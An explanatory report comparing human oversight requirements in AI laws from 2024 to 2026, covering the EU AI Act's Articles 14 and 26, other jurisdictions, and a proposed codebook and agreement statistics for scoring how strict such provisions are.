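# How strict are human oversight requirements in AI laws? A comparison from 2024 to 2026

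## What is a human oversight mandate, and which laws are compared?

A human oversight mandate is a legal provision that calls for a person to supervise, review, overrule or stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Legislators in Europe, Asia and the Americas have written such provisions into AI laws and bills since 2023. The systems they cover screen job applicants, mark exams, score borrowers and select air passengers for closer border checks.

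Much of the early legal debate about human control concerned autonomous weapons and the fear that nobody would be held responsible for the deaths they caused. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) describes how the debate widened to civilian uses when the EU moved to make human involvement compulsory for high-risk AI, lethal or not. The paper identifies three reasons in the literature for involving a person. A person may catch the system's errors and biases. Courts can hold a person liable, but not software. A person can also weigh circumstances that the system has no data on, as when a teacher learns that a failing pupil spends the evenings looking after siblings. The EU AI Act states a narrower purpose for oversight, which is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

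Common objections to human oversight mandates are that overseers may trust the machine too readily, have too little time, or know too little to challenge it. People also often buy AI systems so that nobody has to make each decision, which conflicts with requiring oversight. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), a review of more than 40 regulatory documents, lists this conflict between required human control and autonomous systems among four main problems.

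### Three forms of mandate

Suppose a bank's software assesses a loan application and recommends rejecting it. The law can bring a person into the process at three points.

When a bank uses AI to score loan applications, a law can require human oversight in three ways. A *design duty* obliges the software's maker to build the system so that people can oversee it, for instance by showing a loan officer what drove the score and letting the officer override it. An *operator duty* obliges the organisation using the system, here the bank, to assign people to oversee it. A *right to human review* lets a rejected applicant have a human review the refusal.

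These forms serve different purposes, and a law may have one without the others. If a law imposes only a design duty, a bank's software may have an override button that no employee is responsible for using. With only an operator duty, a loan officer may be given a number and no way to judge it. A right to human review begins only after the harm, and it helps only applicants who know about it and have the energy to use it. But it is the only form that gives applicants themselves any power.

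A right to human review is also different from a right to an explanation, because an applicant can receive a clear explanation of a decision without having the right to have a person review it. The *Comparative table* from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, compares the EU, South Korean and Japanese laws. It lists a right under Article 86 of the EU AI Act to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in certain decisions.

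### The human-review exemption

Some laws contain a *human-review exemption*, under which a system falls outside the law, or outside its strict tier, if a person is sufficiently involved in the decision. Unlike an operator duty, the exemption does not require a person to be involved.

An operator duty and an exemption can look alike on the page, and both may lead to a loan officer reading the file, but their legal consequences are nearly opposite. A bank with an operator duty breaks the law if it leaves the decision to software. Under a law with an exemption, the bank can leave the decision to software, but it must then meet whatever other duties the law contains, such as telling applicants about the software or offering them an appeal. Adding a loan officer under such a law may therefore deprive the applicant of the notice and the appeal, a side effect that an operator duty does not have.

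The effect of an exemption therefore depends on how much human involvement is needed to qualify for it. Companies can easily avoid the rules if a reviewer only has to glance at the output and sign off. But if the reviewer must understand the output, consider other evidence and have the authority to decide differently, the exemption may lead to more real oversight than a vaguely worded duty.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law, restricts significant decisions about people that rest "solely" on automated processing. A lender could try to avoid this restriction by pointing to an employee who made the final decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made that harder, in a case about a loan refused after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender information about the applicant. The court held that calculating a credit score is itself an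 automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. Corrêa and colleagues cite the ruling among those in which the court has linked human intervention to fairness.

Article 22 of the GDPR also uses human involvement both to limit its scope and to define a right. The word "solely" limits the article to decisions made without real human involvement. Where the GDPR permits a fully automated decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the article entitles that person to human intervention. Anyone comparing laws has to record the scope limit and the right separately, because a simple search for the word "human" would count both as oversight.

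### Which systems, and which organisations

Few legislators want to require human oversight of every AI system, so laws usually sort systems by risk and attach the main duties to one category. The EU AI Act has four levels: a short list of banned practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties only, and everything else, which it leaves alone. Its human oversight requirement applies to high-risk systems. South Korea's scheme is simpler. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a system is "high-impact" if it may significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights and operates in a listed area, such as health care, transport or student assessment.

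The loan software would probably qualify under both laws. South Korea gives loan screening as an example, and the National Law Review, a legal news publication, names credit assessment among the uses in Annex III, the EU's list of stand-alone high-risk systems. A chatbot that tells customers the branch's opening hours would ordinarily fall outside both categories, so the oversight duties would not apply to it.

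US state legislators often reach a similar result by attaching duties to *consequential decisions* rather than classifying systems. A consequential decision is one that materially affects a person's access to work, credit, housing, health care, education or similar goods. Legislators usually call the software *automated decision-making technology* (ADMT), which covers tools that make such decisions or materially influence them.

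To assign duties, EU law distinguishes the *provider*, the organisation that makes a system available, from the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. In the example, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Design duties naturally fall on providers and operator duties on deployers. A bank that builds its own scoring system and uses it under its own name is both provider and deployer, so it has both sets of duties.

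The split makes sense because the bank staffs its own loan desk but cannot rewrite the software. It also lets each company blame the other. Corrêa and colleagues argue that the Act only partly supports fair decisions, in part because it divides oversight duties between providers and deployers. Other countries do not always divide these duties the same way. South Korea's oversight duty, for example, falls on "AI business operators", which include both companies offering high-impact AI and companies offering products or services that use it.

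### Bills, enacted laws and applicable duties

News reports often say a country "has" an AI law, which could mean any of three things. A *bill* is a proposal that binds nobody and may change or fail. An *enacted* law has completed the legislative process. An *applicable* duty is one that organisations must obey today. Duties may not apply until months or years after a law is enacted, and different parts of one law can start on different dates.

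The EU AI Act is the clearest example. EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of law, dates the Act to 13 June 2024 and its publication to 12 July 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but in EU usage this means only that the text is part of the law. Each chapter has its own date of application, and the high-risk chapter was due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026.

Nine days before that deadline, the EU published an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, in its Official Journal. It postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In the recitals, the lawmakers attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. As of early December 2026, the world's best-known oversight mandate has been law for more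 than two years, but no company has to comply with it yet.

The European Union still exempts high-risk systems from the Act if they are already on the market when the chapter starts to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. For example, private banks could use loan software put on the market in November 2027 for years without any oversight duty under the Act, provided it is never substantially redesigned. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

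### The six cases

The comparison takes in five national or EU-level instruments and one group of state laws.

| Instrument | Date adopted | Status in early December 2026 | Date its oversight provisions apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 | 13 June 2024; amended 8 July 2026 | Enacted and in force; oversight duties not yet applicable | 2 December 2027 (Annex III uses, such as credit and hiring); 2 August 2028 (AI in regulated products) |
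| South Korea: AI Basic Act | 26 December 2024 | Enacted and applicable | 22 January 2026 |
| Japan: AI Promotion Act | 28 May 2025 | Enacted; fully in force since 1 September 2025 | No specific oversight duty |
| China: Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services | 10 July 2023 | Enacted and applicable | 15 August 2023 (the Measures as a whole) |
| Brazil: Bill 2338/2023 | Not adopted; Senate approval on 10 December 2024 | Bill, before the Chamber of Deputies | None unless enacted |
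| US states: many separate statutes | Varies by statute | Mixed | Varies by statute |

This report includes the EU AI Act because it has the most elaborate oversight provisions and because lawyers elsewhere routinely compare other laws with it. South Korea's AI Basic Act (sometimes translated as the AI Framework Act) is the most similar law. It also has a risk category that carries a duty of human supervision, and that duty already applies.

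Japan provides a contrast because its AI Promotion Act has no risk tiers, no banned uses and no fines. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the Act's only sanction as a "name and shame" mechanism. Leaving Japan out would limit the comparison to governments that chose to regulate firmly, and would make oversight duties look more universal than they are. China's measures, the oldest of the six, govern services that generate text, images and other content for the public, so decisions such as refusing a loan are not their main concern. Including them helps test whether "human oversight" means the same thing when the risk lies in what a system publishes.

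Brazil's AI bill is worth including because it would give people a right to human review, but it has not become law, so its provisions should be listed separately from binding duties. The Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* shows that the Senate approved the bill and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. The news outlet Brasil de Fato (2024) reported at the time that the bill sorts AI systems by level of risk, much as the EU does. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported in July that the vote would wait until after the October elections. On 1 October, the Senate's own news service, in Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026), described the bill as still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached. Caldero (2026), in *Brazil's AI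 Bill and News Copyright*, still referred to it as a bill on 5 November.

This report uses "US state laws" as a convenient label, but each state has its own legislature, definitions and start dates, so a company can face a duty in one state but not in another. State legislatures passed a record number of AI-related bills, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University. Many of these have little to do with supervising decisions. The 2025 laws in the survey include a Utah act on mental health chatbots and California acts on deepfakes and on marking the origin of AI-generated content. The comparison includes the states because some of their other statutes regulate consequential decisions, and because the difference between a duty and a human-review exemption greatly affects how those statutes work.

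The states' authority to regulate AI is also less settled than a national legislature's. In July 2025 the US Senate struck a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a spending bill. That December, the White House issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI laws, according to Stanford HAI. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute on its own, so the statutes remained law, but the federal government now openly opposed many of them.

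## How can stringency be coded consistently?

To call one law stricter than another, readers need a measure that others could apply to the same texts with the same result. *Stringency* means how much a provision demands, how many it applies to, and what the consequence is for failing to comply. A *codebook* is a set of written rules for scoring legal texts consistently. Researchers have built several scoring schemes for AI law, and older ones exist for pollution and pandemic rules, but most measure something other than human oversight.

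### Why counting does not work

The easiest measure is a count of laws or legislative mentions. *AI Index* figures quoted in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) show that 32 countries enacted at least one AI-related bill between 2016 and 2023, for a total of 148. Mentions of AI in legislative proceedings rose from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023. These numbers are a fair guide to how much legislators talk about AI, but not to what they require. A two-page act on labelling deepfakes counts as much as the EU AI Act, and a country that spreads its rules over ten statutes scores higher than one that puts the same rules in a single statute.

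Counting the phrase "human oversight" is also an unreliable way to measure stringency. The phrase may appear only in a non-binding preamble, while a law that uses "supervision" or "intervention" for the same requirement would score zero. Human-review exemptions cause the worst errors, because a statute with one may mention human review as often as a statute that requires it. A keyword search is still a good way to find candidate passages, but as Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, a coder then has to read the surrounding text to learn whether the provision applies and whom it binds.

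### What existing AI schemes measure

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) sorts five early instruments, including the EU AI Act, China's generative AI measures and Brazil's bill, by eleven metrics:

- adoption status
- novelty (new law or adapted old law)
- maturity of the jurisdiction's other digital law
- reach
- enforcement
- sanctions
- operationalization, such as standards and audits
- international cooperation
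- stakeholder consultation
- regulatory approach (before or after deployment)
- regulatory focus (technologies or uses)

The researchers considered only binding instruments and checked their readings with regulators and independent experts. They included an element in the taxonomy only if a reader could assess it easily and without much discretion.

The rule makes the results more reliable, but it favors requirements that are easy to check. It is much easier to tell whether a law provides for fines than whether a reviewer has real power to disagree with a machine, and none of the eleven metrics deals with human oversight. Under another selection rule, the taxonomy is supposed to use elements that appear in all the documents. That makes a requirement found in only some of them a poor candidate, even though such requirements are a large part of what makes one law stricter than another.

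*The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model* (Gao, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid that crosses five components of AI (humans and organisations, algorithms, data, computing power and energy) with three regulatory tools (registration, monitoring and enforcement). Under "humans and organisations", it records which EU authorities carry out the AI Act and whether AI practitioners and businesses must register. These entries show who supervises the industry, but not whether anyone at a bank, for example, must supervise its loan software.

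Points systems produce the results that are easiest to quote. Comparitech's *AI legislation*, a ranking of 178 countries by a consumer technology website, awards up to 14 points: two for an enacted AI law or one for a proposed law, one for supplementary legislation, and the rest for provisions such as protection from deepfakes, a regulator or a rule against bias. Denmark, France and Greece lead with 13. The other EU countries get 12, South Korea 10 and the United States 4, partly because Comparitech leaves out state laws. The scheme has no point for human oversight, although the article mentions that Bahrain prohibits AI decisions made without it. Any punishment gets one point, so South Korea's fines of just over $20,000 score the same as the EU's, which can exceed $40 million or reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

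Comparitech's scores also show why a scheme needs *anchors*, written descriptions of what earns each score. Direct protection for workers earns two points and indirect protection earns one. Comparitech describes the EU's protection as direct in its key findings but as indirect in its list of the Act's points. The EU's total of 12 adds up only if the protection is direct.

Ria's *AI Regulation Map* is broader still, with 196 countries scored from 1 to 5 on five dimensions: regulation status, range of policy instruments, enforcement, where authority sits, and who takes part in making policy. Ria, a software engineer in Chile, averages the first three into a "maturity index" and leaves out the other two because they describe how a country governs rather than how well it does so. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, does the research and scoring every month. Ria acknowledges that nobody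 audits this work.

The larger difficulty is that the top score on Ria's scale, a 5, means the global frontier at the time of scoring, as set by the two or three most advanced jurisdictions. A country's score can therefore fall even when its laws have not changed. That may be acceptable for showing which countries are ahead today, but it makes the scale unsuitable for measuring whether laws are growing more alike, because a change in the standard would look like a change in the laws.

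These schemes also differ on whether to include voluntary guidance. Ziosi, Roberts and Guedes, in *A Comparative Framework for AI Regulatory Policy*, include it because many governments prefer guidance to binding rules and would otherwise be overlooked. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* objects that mixing the two can overstate how well the law protects people. Both positions are reasonable. Leaving guidance out would omit much of what Japan does, but treating it as law would make Japan's requirements look stricter than they are.

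Prabhakar and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring legal force separately from detail. On their scale of 1 to 5, the EU and South Korean acts would each earn a 5 for legal force, and Singapore's detailed but voluntary framework a 2. Other criteria cover the quality of the contents. One of the 25 criteria is human oversight, scored on whether a responsible person can pause or restrict a system, correct it, or retire it. It carries 4% of the total under the default weights, so a country with the best possible score on oversight would finish only 0.16 points ahead of a country with the worst if they were equal on everything else. The scoring framework also excludes state laws unless the user includes them, and Prabhakar and colleagues have yet to apply it to complete sets of national policies.

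### What older stringency indices offer

Economists faced a similar problem in comparing environmental policies, since one country may tax carbon while another limits smokestack emissions. *Measuring environmental policy stringency in OECD countries* (Kruse, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2022) scores 13 policy instruments in 40 countries on a common scale of 0 to 6 for the years 1990 to 2020. A country without the policy scores 0. For most instruments, values above the 90th percentile of observed policies score 6, and the thresholds for the other scores divide the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles into five equal steps. For schemes that require a share of electricity to come from green sources, the 10th percentile is 2% and the 90th is 17%, so each step is three percentage points.

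This method can't set thresholds for six AI laws, because six is too few and "must be able to override" has no natural unit, so the anchors have to be defined in words. Two details of the index are still useful as warnings.

Kruse and colleagues note in a footnote that their scores for taxes and emissions trading do not account for exemptions or the share of emissions covered. A high carbon tax that exempts heavy industry can therefore score as high as one with no exemptions. A codebook for AI laws with the same gap would omit the human-review exemption.

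The other warning is that equal weights still reflect a choice about how to divide up the subject. In the paper, three groups of policies have equal weight, as do the policies within most groups. Because the groups differ in size, public research spending ends up with 16.5% of the total and each tax with 5.5%.

The Oxford COVID-19 index is a closer model, since its compilers had to grade words and not prices. Hale, Anania and colleagues (2022), in *Variation in government responses to COVID-19*, describe how a team of more than a hundred Oxford students and staff read press releases and news articles and graded each measure on a short scale with written anchors. For face coverings, 0 means no policy, 1 a recommendation, and 4 a requirement to wear one everywhere outside the home. (That scale mixes two things that a legal codebook should keep apart, namely whether a rule binds people and how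 far it reaches.) The coders also noted whether most measures applied across the whole territory or only in part of it. Their worked example follows this formula for each measure:

**score = 100 × (v − 0.5 × (F − f)) / N**

Here *v* is the grade and *N* is the highest grade on that scale. *F* is 1 if coders record geographic reach for the measure and 0 if they do not. *f* is 1 if the measure applies everywhere and 0 if it applies only in some places. The formula therefore subtracts half a grade from a regional measure and nothing from a nationwide one. For example, an order to cancel public events is grade 2 on a scale that ends at 2. If the order covers only one region, the score is 100 × (2 − 0.5) / 2, or 75. A nationwide order would score 100. The paper's prose describes the half point the other way round, but its numbers fit the formula above. The stringency index is the plain average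 of nine such scores.

Hale and colleagues warn that the index does not measure how well a policy works or how firmly it is enforced. The same caution applies to scores for AI laws, because those scores describe only the text of the laws.

### A codebook for oversight provisions

The codebook below borrows from all of these schemes. It is an illustration made for this comparison, not an established instrument, and another author could reasonably set some of the boundaries differently. It has seven dimensions, each scored from 0 to 3.

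| Dimension | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | No oversight provision | Non-binding, such as guidance or principles | Binding but qualified, for instance by "where feasible" | Binding, with no such qualifier |
| Coverage (eight decision domains) | None | One or two | Three to five | Six or more |
| Human-review exemption | No oversight provision, or any human involvement removes the duty | A person's approval of the decision removes the duty | Only review that passes a demanding written test removes the duty | Human involvement never removes the duty |
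| Powers the overseer must have (understand, interpret, override, stop) | None | One | Two or three | All four |
| Competence, training and authority of the overseer | None | One of the three | Two of the three | All three |
| Right to human review | None | A right with conditions, such as feasibility | An unconditional right to have a person look again | The same, by a person with authority to change the decision |
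| Sanction | None | Only for defying an authority's order | Fine with a fixed cap | Fine that can rise with turnover |

The eight domains are work; credit; insurance; housing; education; health care; public benefits; and policing, borders and courts. Coders use the same list for every law. Otherwise, they might measure each law against its own list of categories, and both the EU's and South Korea's would appear complete.

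The four powers are easiest to tell apart with an example, such as a loan officer who uses scoring software. She *understands* the system if she knows its capabilities and limits, such as a tendency to misjudge self-employed applicants. She *interprets* it if she can make sense of a particular score. She *overrides* it if she approves a loan that it would refuse, and *stops* it if she halts it altogether. A law that requires only "appropriate human oversight" specifies none of these powers and gets 0 in that row, even if its wording is firm.

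The codebook gives a score of 0 on the exemption row to any law that requires no oversight. Such a law has nothing to exempt anyone from, so a coder who only looked for exemptions would find none and award full marks. This row also requires the most judgement, because the coder must decide when a test for human review is "demanding". A test scores 2 if the reviewer must understand the output, consider other evidence and have authority to decide differently. If any of these is missing, the score is 1 at most.

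Following Prabhakar and colleagues, coders choose the highest anchor whose whole description fits the text. They also record the article and wording behind each score. A right to an explanation does not raise the score in the sixth row. Coders count only sanctions for breaching the oversight provisions, not fines for banned practices elsewhere in the same law. They note whether a law contains a design duty, an operator duty or both, but do not score this because neither duty is stricter than the other.

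The total still contains hidden weights. Two of the seven rows concern the overseer, so a law that describes this person carefully gains more points than a law that gives applicants a strong right to review. Readers who care mainly about applicants can use the sixth row instead of the total.

### Two ways to combine the scores

A single number requires a formula. The *plain mean* treats all seven dimensions alike:

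**plain mean = (legal force + the other six scores) / 7**

In the *force-weighted score*, legal force multiplies the rest:

**force-weighted score = (legal force / 3) × (sum of the other six scores) / 6**

Both scales run from 0 to 3. Two invented countries illustrate the difference between them. Country A has published long, careful guidelines that no company has to follow. Country B has a short statute that specifies one power for the overseer and little else, but companies must obey it.

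| Dimension | Country A: guidelines | Country B: statute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | 1 | 3 |
| Coverage | 3 | 2 |
| Human-review exemption | 3 | 2 |
| Powers | 3 | 1 |
| Competence, training and authority | 3 | 1 |
| Right to human review | 2 | 1 |
| Sanction | 0 | 2 |
| **Plain mean** | **2.14** | **1.71** |
| **Force-weighted score** | **0.78** | **1.50** |

By the plain mean, country A is clearly stricter than country B (15 / 7 against 12 / 7). The force-weighted version uses the same scores but reverses the ranking. A's six other scores average 2.33, but its legal force score of 1 reduces that to a third, so B comes out almost twice as strict.

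The choice between the formulas depends on whether detail can make up for a lack of force. The plain mean assumes that it can, while the force-weighted score assumes that it mostly cannot and gives no voluntary text more than 1, however thorough. An applicant who was refused a mortgage would probably prefer the force-weighted score, since she cannot enforce a guideline in court. But voluntary rules sometimes affect conduct more than their legal status suggests. Ziosi and colleagues describe how Japan's government relies on long-standing trust with companies and expects them to comply without compelling them. For such a country, the force-weighted score may be too harsh.

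The formula has two other weaknesses. Voluntary rules seldom carry penalties, so they lose points in the sanction row and again when the score is multiplied by legal force. The formula also treats the numbers as exact measurements. Prabhakar and colleagues caution that ordered anchors need not be equally far apart, yet multiplying by legal force means that the words "where feasible" reduce a law's score by exactly one third, a fraction that no legal theory supports.

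For these reasons, it makes sense to report both results alongside the seven separate scores. A law that ranks high on both does so regardless of the formula, and if the two results disagree, the reader can see that legal force is the cause. Prabhakar and colleagues add the useful safeguard of fixing the weights before scoring begins, so that nobody can adjust them after seeing which country benefits.

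### Dates and missing information

Every score needs a date. In 2024, Ziosi and colleagues reported that South Korea's AI bill, whose text was not yet public, had no sanctions for non-compliance. The Act that followed provides for fines. Without dates, these two correct descriptions would appear to contradict each other in a codebook. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* uses as its American example an executive order on AI that President Trump had revoked by the time the paper came out. Prabhakar and colleagues deal with this problem by freezing the set of documents on a stated day. Any later change in the law produces a new version of the score, and the old one stays on file.

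AI laws need two scores for each date, since an enacted duty may not yet apply. The *score on paper* covers the provisions as written, while the *score in application* covers only those that organisations must follow on that date. For example, a hypothetical law enacted in 2024 whose duties start in 2027 would have the same score on paper throughout, but its score in application would be 0 until 2027. A bill has only a score on paper, which coders should label "proposed". If legislators later weaken a duty, the score on paper falls, but postponing the duty affects only the score in application.

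Missing information is a separate problem, and existing indices handle it differently. Hale and colleagues count a missing value as 0. In their worked example, a country with no data on workplace closures scores 43.98 on the stringency index. Averaging only the other eight measures would have given 49.48. They admit that their method "punishes" countries with less information, but prefer this to drawing conclusions from too little information. Kruse and colleagues estimated the missing 15% of their observations, mostly from neighbouring years. That is reasonable for a fuel tax that changes a little each year, but there is no sensible way to estimate a missing clause in a statute.

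Prabhakar and colleagues offer the best model for legal texts. They give their lowest score only after a search that supports a finding of absence. When a coder cannot tell, perhaps because an implementing decree is unavailable in a language they read, they mark the item "not scorable" and leave it out of the average. The researchers publish the result with a note of how much of the scheme the coder could score. The codebook above follows the same approach, so a 0 means that someone read the whole law and found nothing. This matters when comparing Korean, Japanese, Chinese and Portuguese texts, because a coder could easily mistake a poor translation for a weak law.

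### Checking that two coders agree

Two people may read the same written anchors differently. The usual check is *double coding*, in which two coders score every law separately before they discuss it. Prabhakar and colleagues also keep the first scores on record after the coders have settled their differences. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* used regular review meetings to resolve discrepancies. Such meetings are a good way to reach a considered answer, but they do not show how often the written rules alone would have produced the same answer.

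The share of identical scores is too generous a measure of agreement, since two people who scored at random would also agree now and then. *Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for this:

**alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)**

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Suppose two coders score the human-review exemption in seven invented laws.

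| | Law 1 | Law 2 | Law 3 | Law 4 | Law 5 | Law 6 | Law 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coder | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Second coder | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The two coders agree on six laws out of seven, or 86%. Squaring the difference between their scores is a simple way to measure the size of a disagreement. Law 3 gives (3 − 1)² = 4 and the others give 0, so the average is 4 / 7, or 0.57. The disagreement expected by chance is the average squared difference over every possible pair of the 14 pooled scores, which is 1.98. Alpha is then 1 − 0.57 / 1.98, or 0.71.

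If the second coder had given Law 3 a 2 instead of a 1, the coders would still agree on six laws out of seven, but alpha would be 0.92 because the disagreement is smaller. The scores are ranks, not quantities, so an ordinal version of alpha suits them better. It measures the distance between two grades by how many scores fall between them, and gives 0.63 for the larger disagreement and 0.88 for the smaller one. Prabhakar and colleagues recommend this version for three or more coders and a related statistic, weighted kappa, for two. With so few laws, a dispute over one of them changes either statistic a lot. For a comparison of six cases, alpha is therefore only a rough warning, and a list of the disagreements is more informative.

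Agreement can be hard to reach in legal coding. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how people can interrupt AI agents, two coders classified incidents and chose the same value 91% of the time on a preliminary screen, 80% on the stop mechanism and 60% on feasibility. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32. Kappa was much lower than the raw percentages because most incidents fell into a single category, "no stop". On the preliminary screen, the two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 83% agreement, which left the coders little room to do better. The same will happen in any row of the codebook where nearly every law scores 0, so the raw percentage should be reported alongside kappa.

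Finer categories make coders disagree more. For *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), two doctoral researchers in law sorted Reddit users' reactions to AI-generated legal advice. Their alpha was 0.66 for ten types of stance. On a more detailed set of risk categories, where a post could have several labels, the overlap between their choices averaged only 0.36 out of 1. This is one reason to use only four grades per dimension. Coders would probably disagree more often on a scale of 0 to 10, even though it would look more precise.

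### Language models as coders

Double coding is slow, and a language model can read a statute in any major language in seconds. *The Law of Stop* cites a 2024 article by Jonathan Choi, which found that GPT-4, now an old model, did about as well as human coders in empirical legal research. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, a model's stance classifications agreed well with two experts' final labels (kappa = 0.74), and better than the experts had agreed with each other before settling their differences. But those texts were Reddit comments, which are much shorter than a statute and have no cross-references.

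Other researchers use models as assistants. For *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026), a study of 138 documents on generative AI at Australian universities, a researcher led the main coding with help from a Claude agent and checked quotations and page references before accepting a result. A second coder then worked without AI. Comparing the two coders' results tests the researcher and the model together, so it cannot show how the model would have performed alone. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses a similar process for national rules, in which a model proposes codes and researchers check each one.

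*Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) reports a more direct test on legal duties, although the test concerns whether particular cases comply with a rule, not how strict the rule is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled cases under a transparency article of the EU AI Act, an information duty in the GDPR and a US rule for securities brokers. It labelled each case as meeting the duty, not meeting it or falling outside it. Human annotators then checked 75 of the labels.

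The model's answer differed from the annotators' most common answer in 18 cases. In 12 of these, a person judged that the duty did not apply, while the model labeled it as applicable and broken. The annotators also disagreed among themselves. After the researchers gave them a written rubric for 35 contested cases, pairs of annotators agreed with each other at kappas of 0.73 to 0.91, but annotators agreed with the model's labels at only 0.57 to 0.61. In five of the 75 cases, all the annotators still rejected the model's label.

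A model that too readily finds that a duty applies would overrate coverage and overlook human-review exemptions, making laws look stricter than they are. The rows on coverage and exemptions need a human coder who reads the definitions and scope clauses in full. A model is a safer second reader for the rows on powers and training, where coding mostly means finding listed items in the text and a person can check each one against the quoted article.

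## What does the EU AI Act require?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them for human oversight, and Article 26 requires deployers, among other duties, to oversee the systems in operation. Neither article applies before December 2027. Until then, people who object to a decision made by software must rely mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR, an older rule that works quite differently.

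### Article 14: what the provider must build

The first paragraph of Article 14 contains the general rule. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. For example, a company that sells CV-screening software can't meet this duty just by testing the product carefully before release, because recruiters must be able to oversee it while they use it.

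Paragraph 2 extends the aim of oversight beyond normal use to reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as an employer ranking managers with a tool made for warehouse jobs. It emphasizes risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality and accuracy, so oversight is partly a backstop to those requirements.

Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the software where technically feasible, such as an override button. It can also, or instead, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as checking a sample of rejected CVs every week. Because either kind is enough, some of the oversight may exist only as instructions in the manual until an employer acts on them.

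Paragraph 4, the most detailed, lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do, including staying alert to *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Example: a recruiter using CV-screening software |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | She knows that it handles career breaks badly, and notices if it starts rejecting everyone from one university |
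| Remain aware of automation bias | The software reminds her that a high ranking is only a recommendation |
| Interpret the output correctly | She can find out what lies behind a score of 62 |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She interviews an applicant whom the software ranked last |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She stops the screening halfway through a batch, and no rejection letters go out |

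The provider has to enable the overseer to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate", so it could argue that a particular product does not need all five. The item on automation bias requires only awareness of the problem, and a provider does not have to show that recruiters using the product resist it.

More importantly, Article 14 gives the overseer abilities but doesn't require her to use them on any particular decision. It would allow an employer to let the software reject 10,000 applicants automatically while one trained employee watches the overall pattern, as long as this amount of supervision suited the risk.

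Only paragraph 5 requires people to check individual results. It applies to remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for instance by matching faces on station cameras against a database. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

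The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border forces are the most obvious users of face recognition at a distance, so this exception could remove much of the rule's practical value. Police must still follow the rule in countries where no such law applies.

### Article 26: who must do the overseeing

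Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The article does not define these terms or specify a number of staff or a minimum time per case. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. An employer could assign one recruiter or twenty, and a dispute about whether one was enough would depend on how "necessary" is interpreted.

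Deployers must also take measures to use the system according to the provider's instructions. This duty makes the written measures in Article 14(3) binding on the employer. If the manual requires recruiters to check a sample of rejected CVs every week, an employer who ignores this requirement risks breaching Article 26.

Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. A bank that follows the governance rules in financial services law automatically meets the monitoring duty, but it must still assign competent people to oversee the system.

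When police use a system to search recorded footage, Article 26 prohibits them from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. One officer's involvement may be enough to satisfy this, so it is weaker than the two-person rule, but it has no exception, and national law cannot set it aside on grounds of proportionality.

### Listed systems that avoid the high-risk category

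Both duties depend on the system being high-risk. Annex III lists the relevant uses, but a system on the list can still fall outside the category. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, paragraph 3 exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system has to meet at least one of four conditions:

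- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting scanned documents by type.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done, such as the wording of a finished letter.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment "without proper human review".
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating an applicant's certificates.

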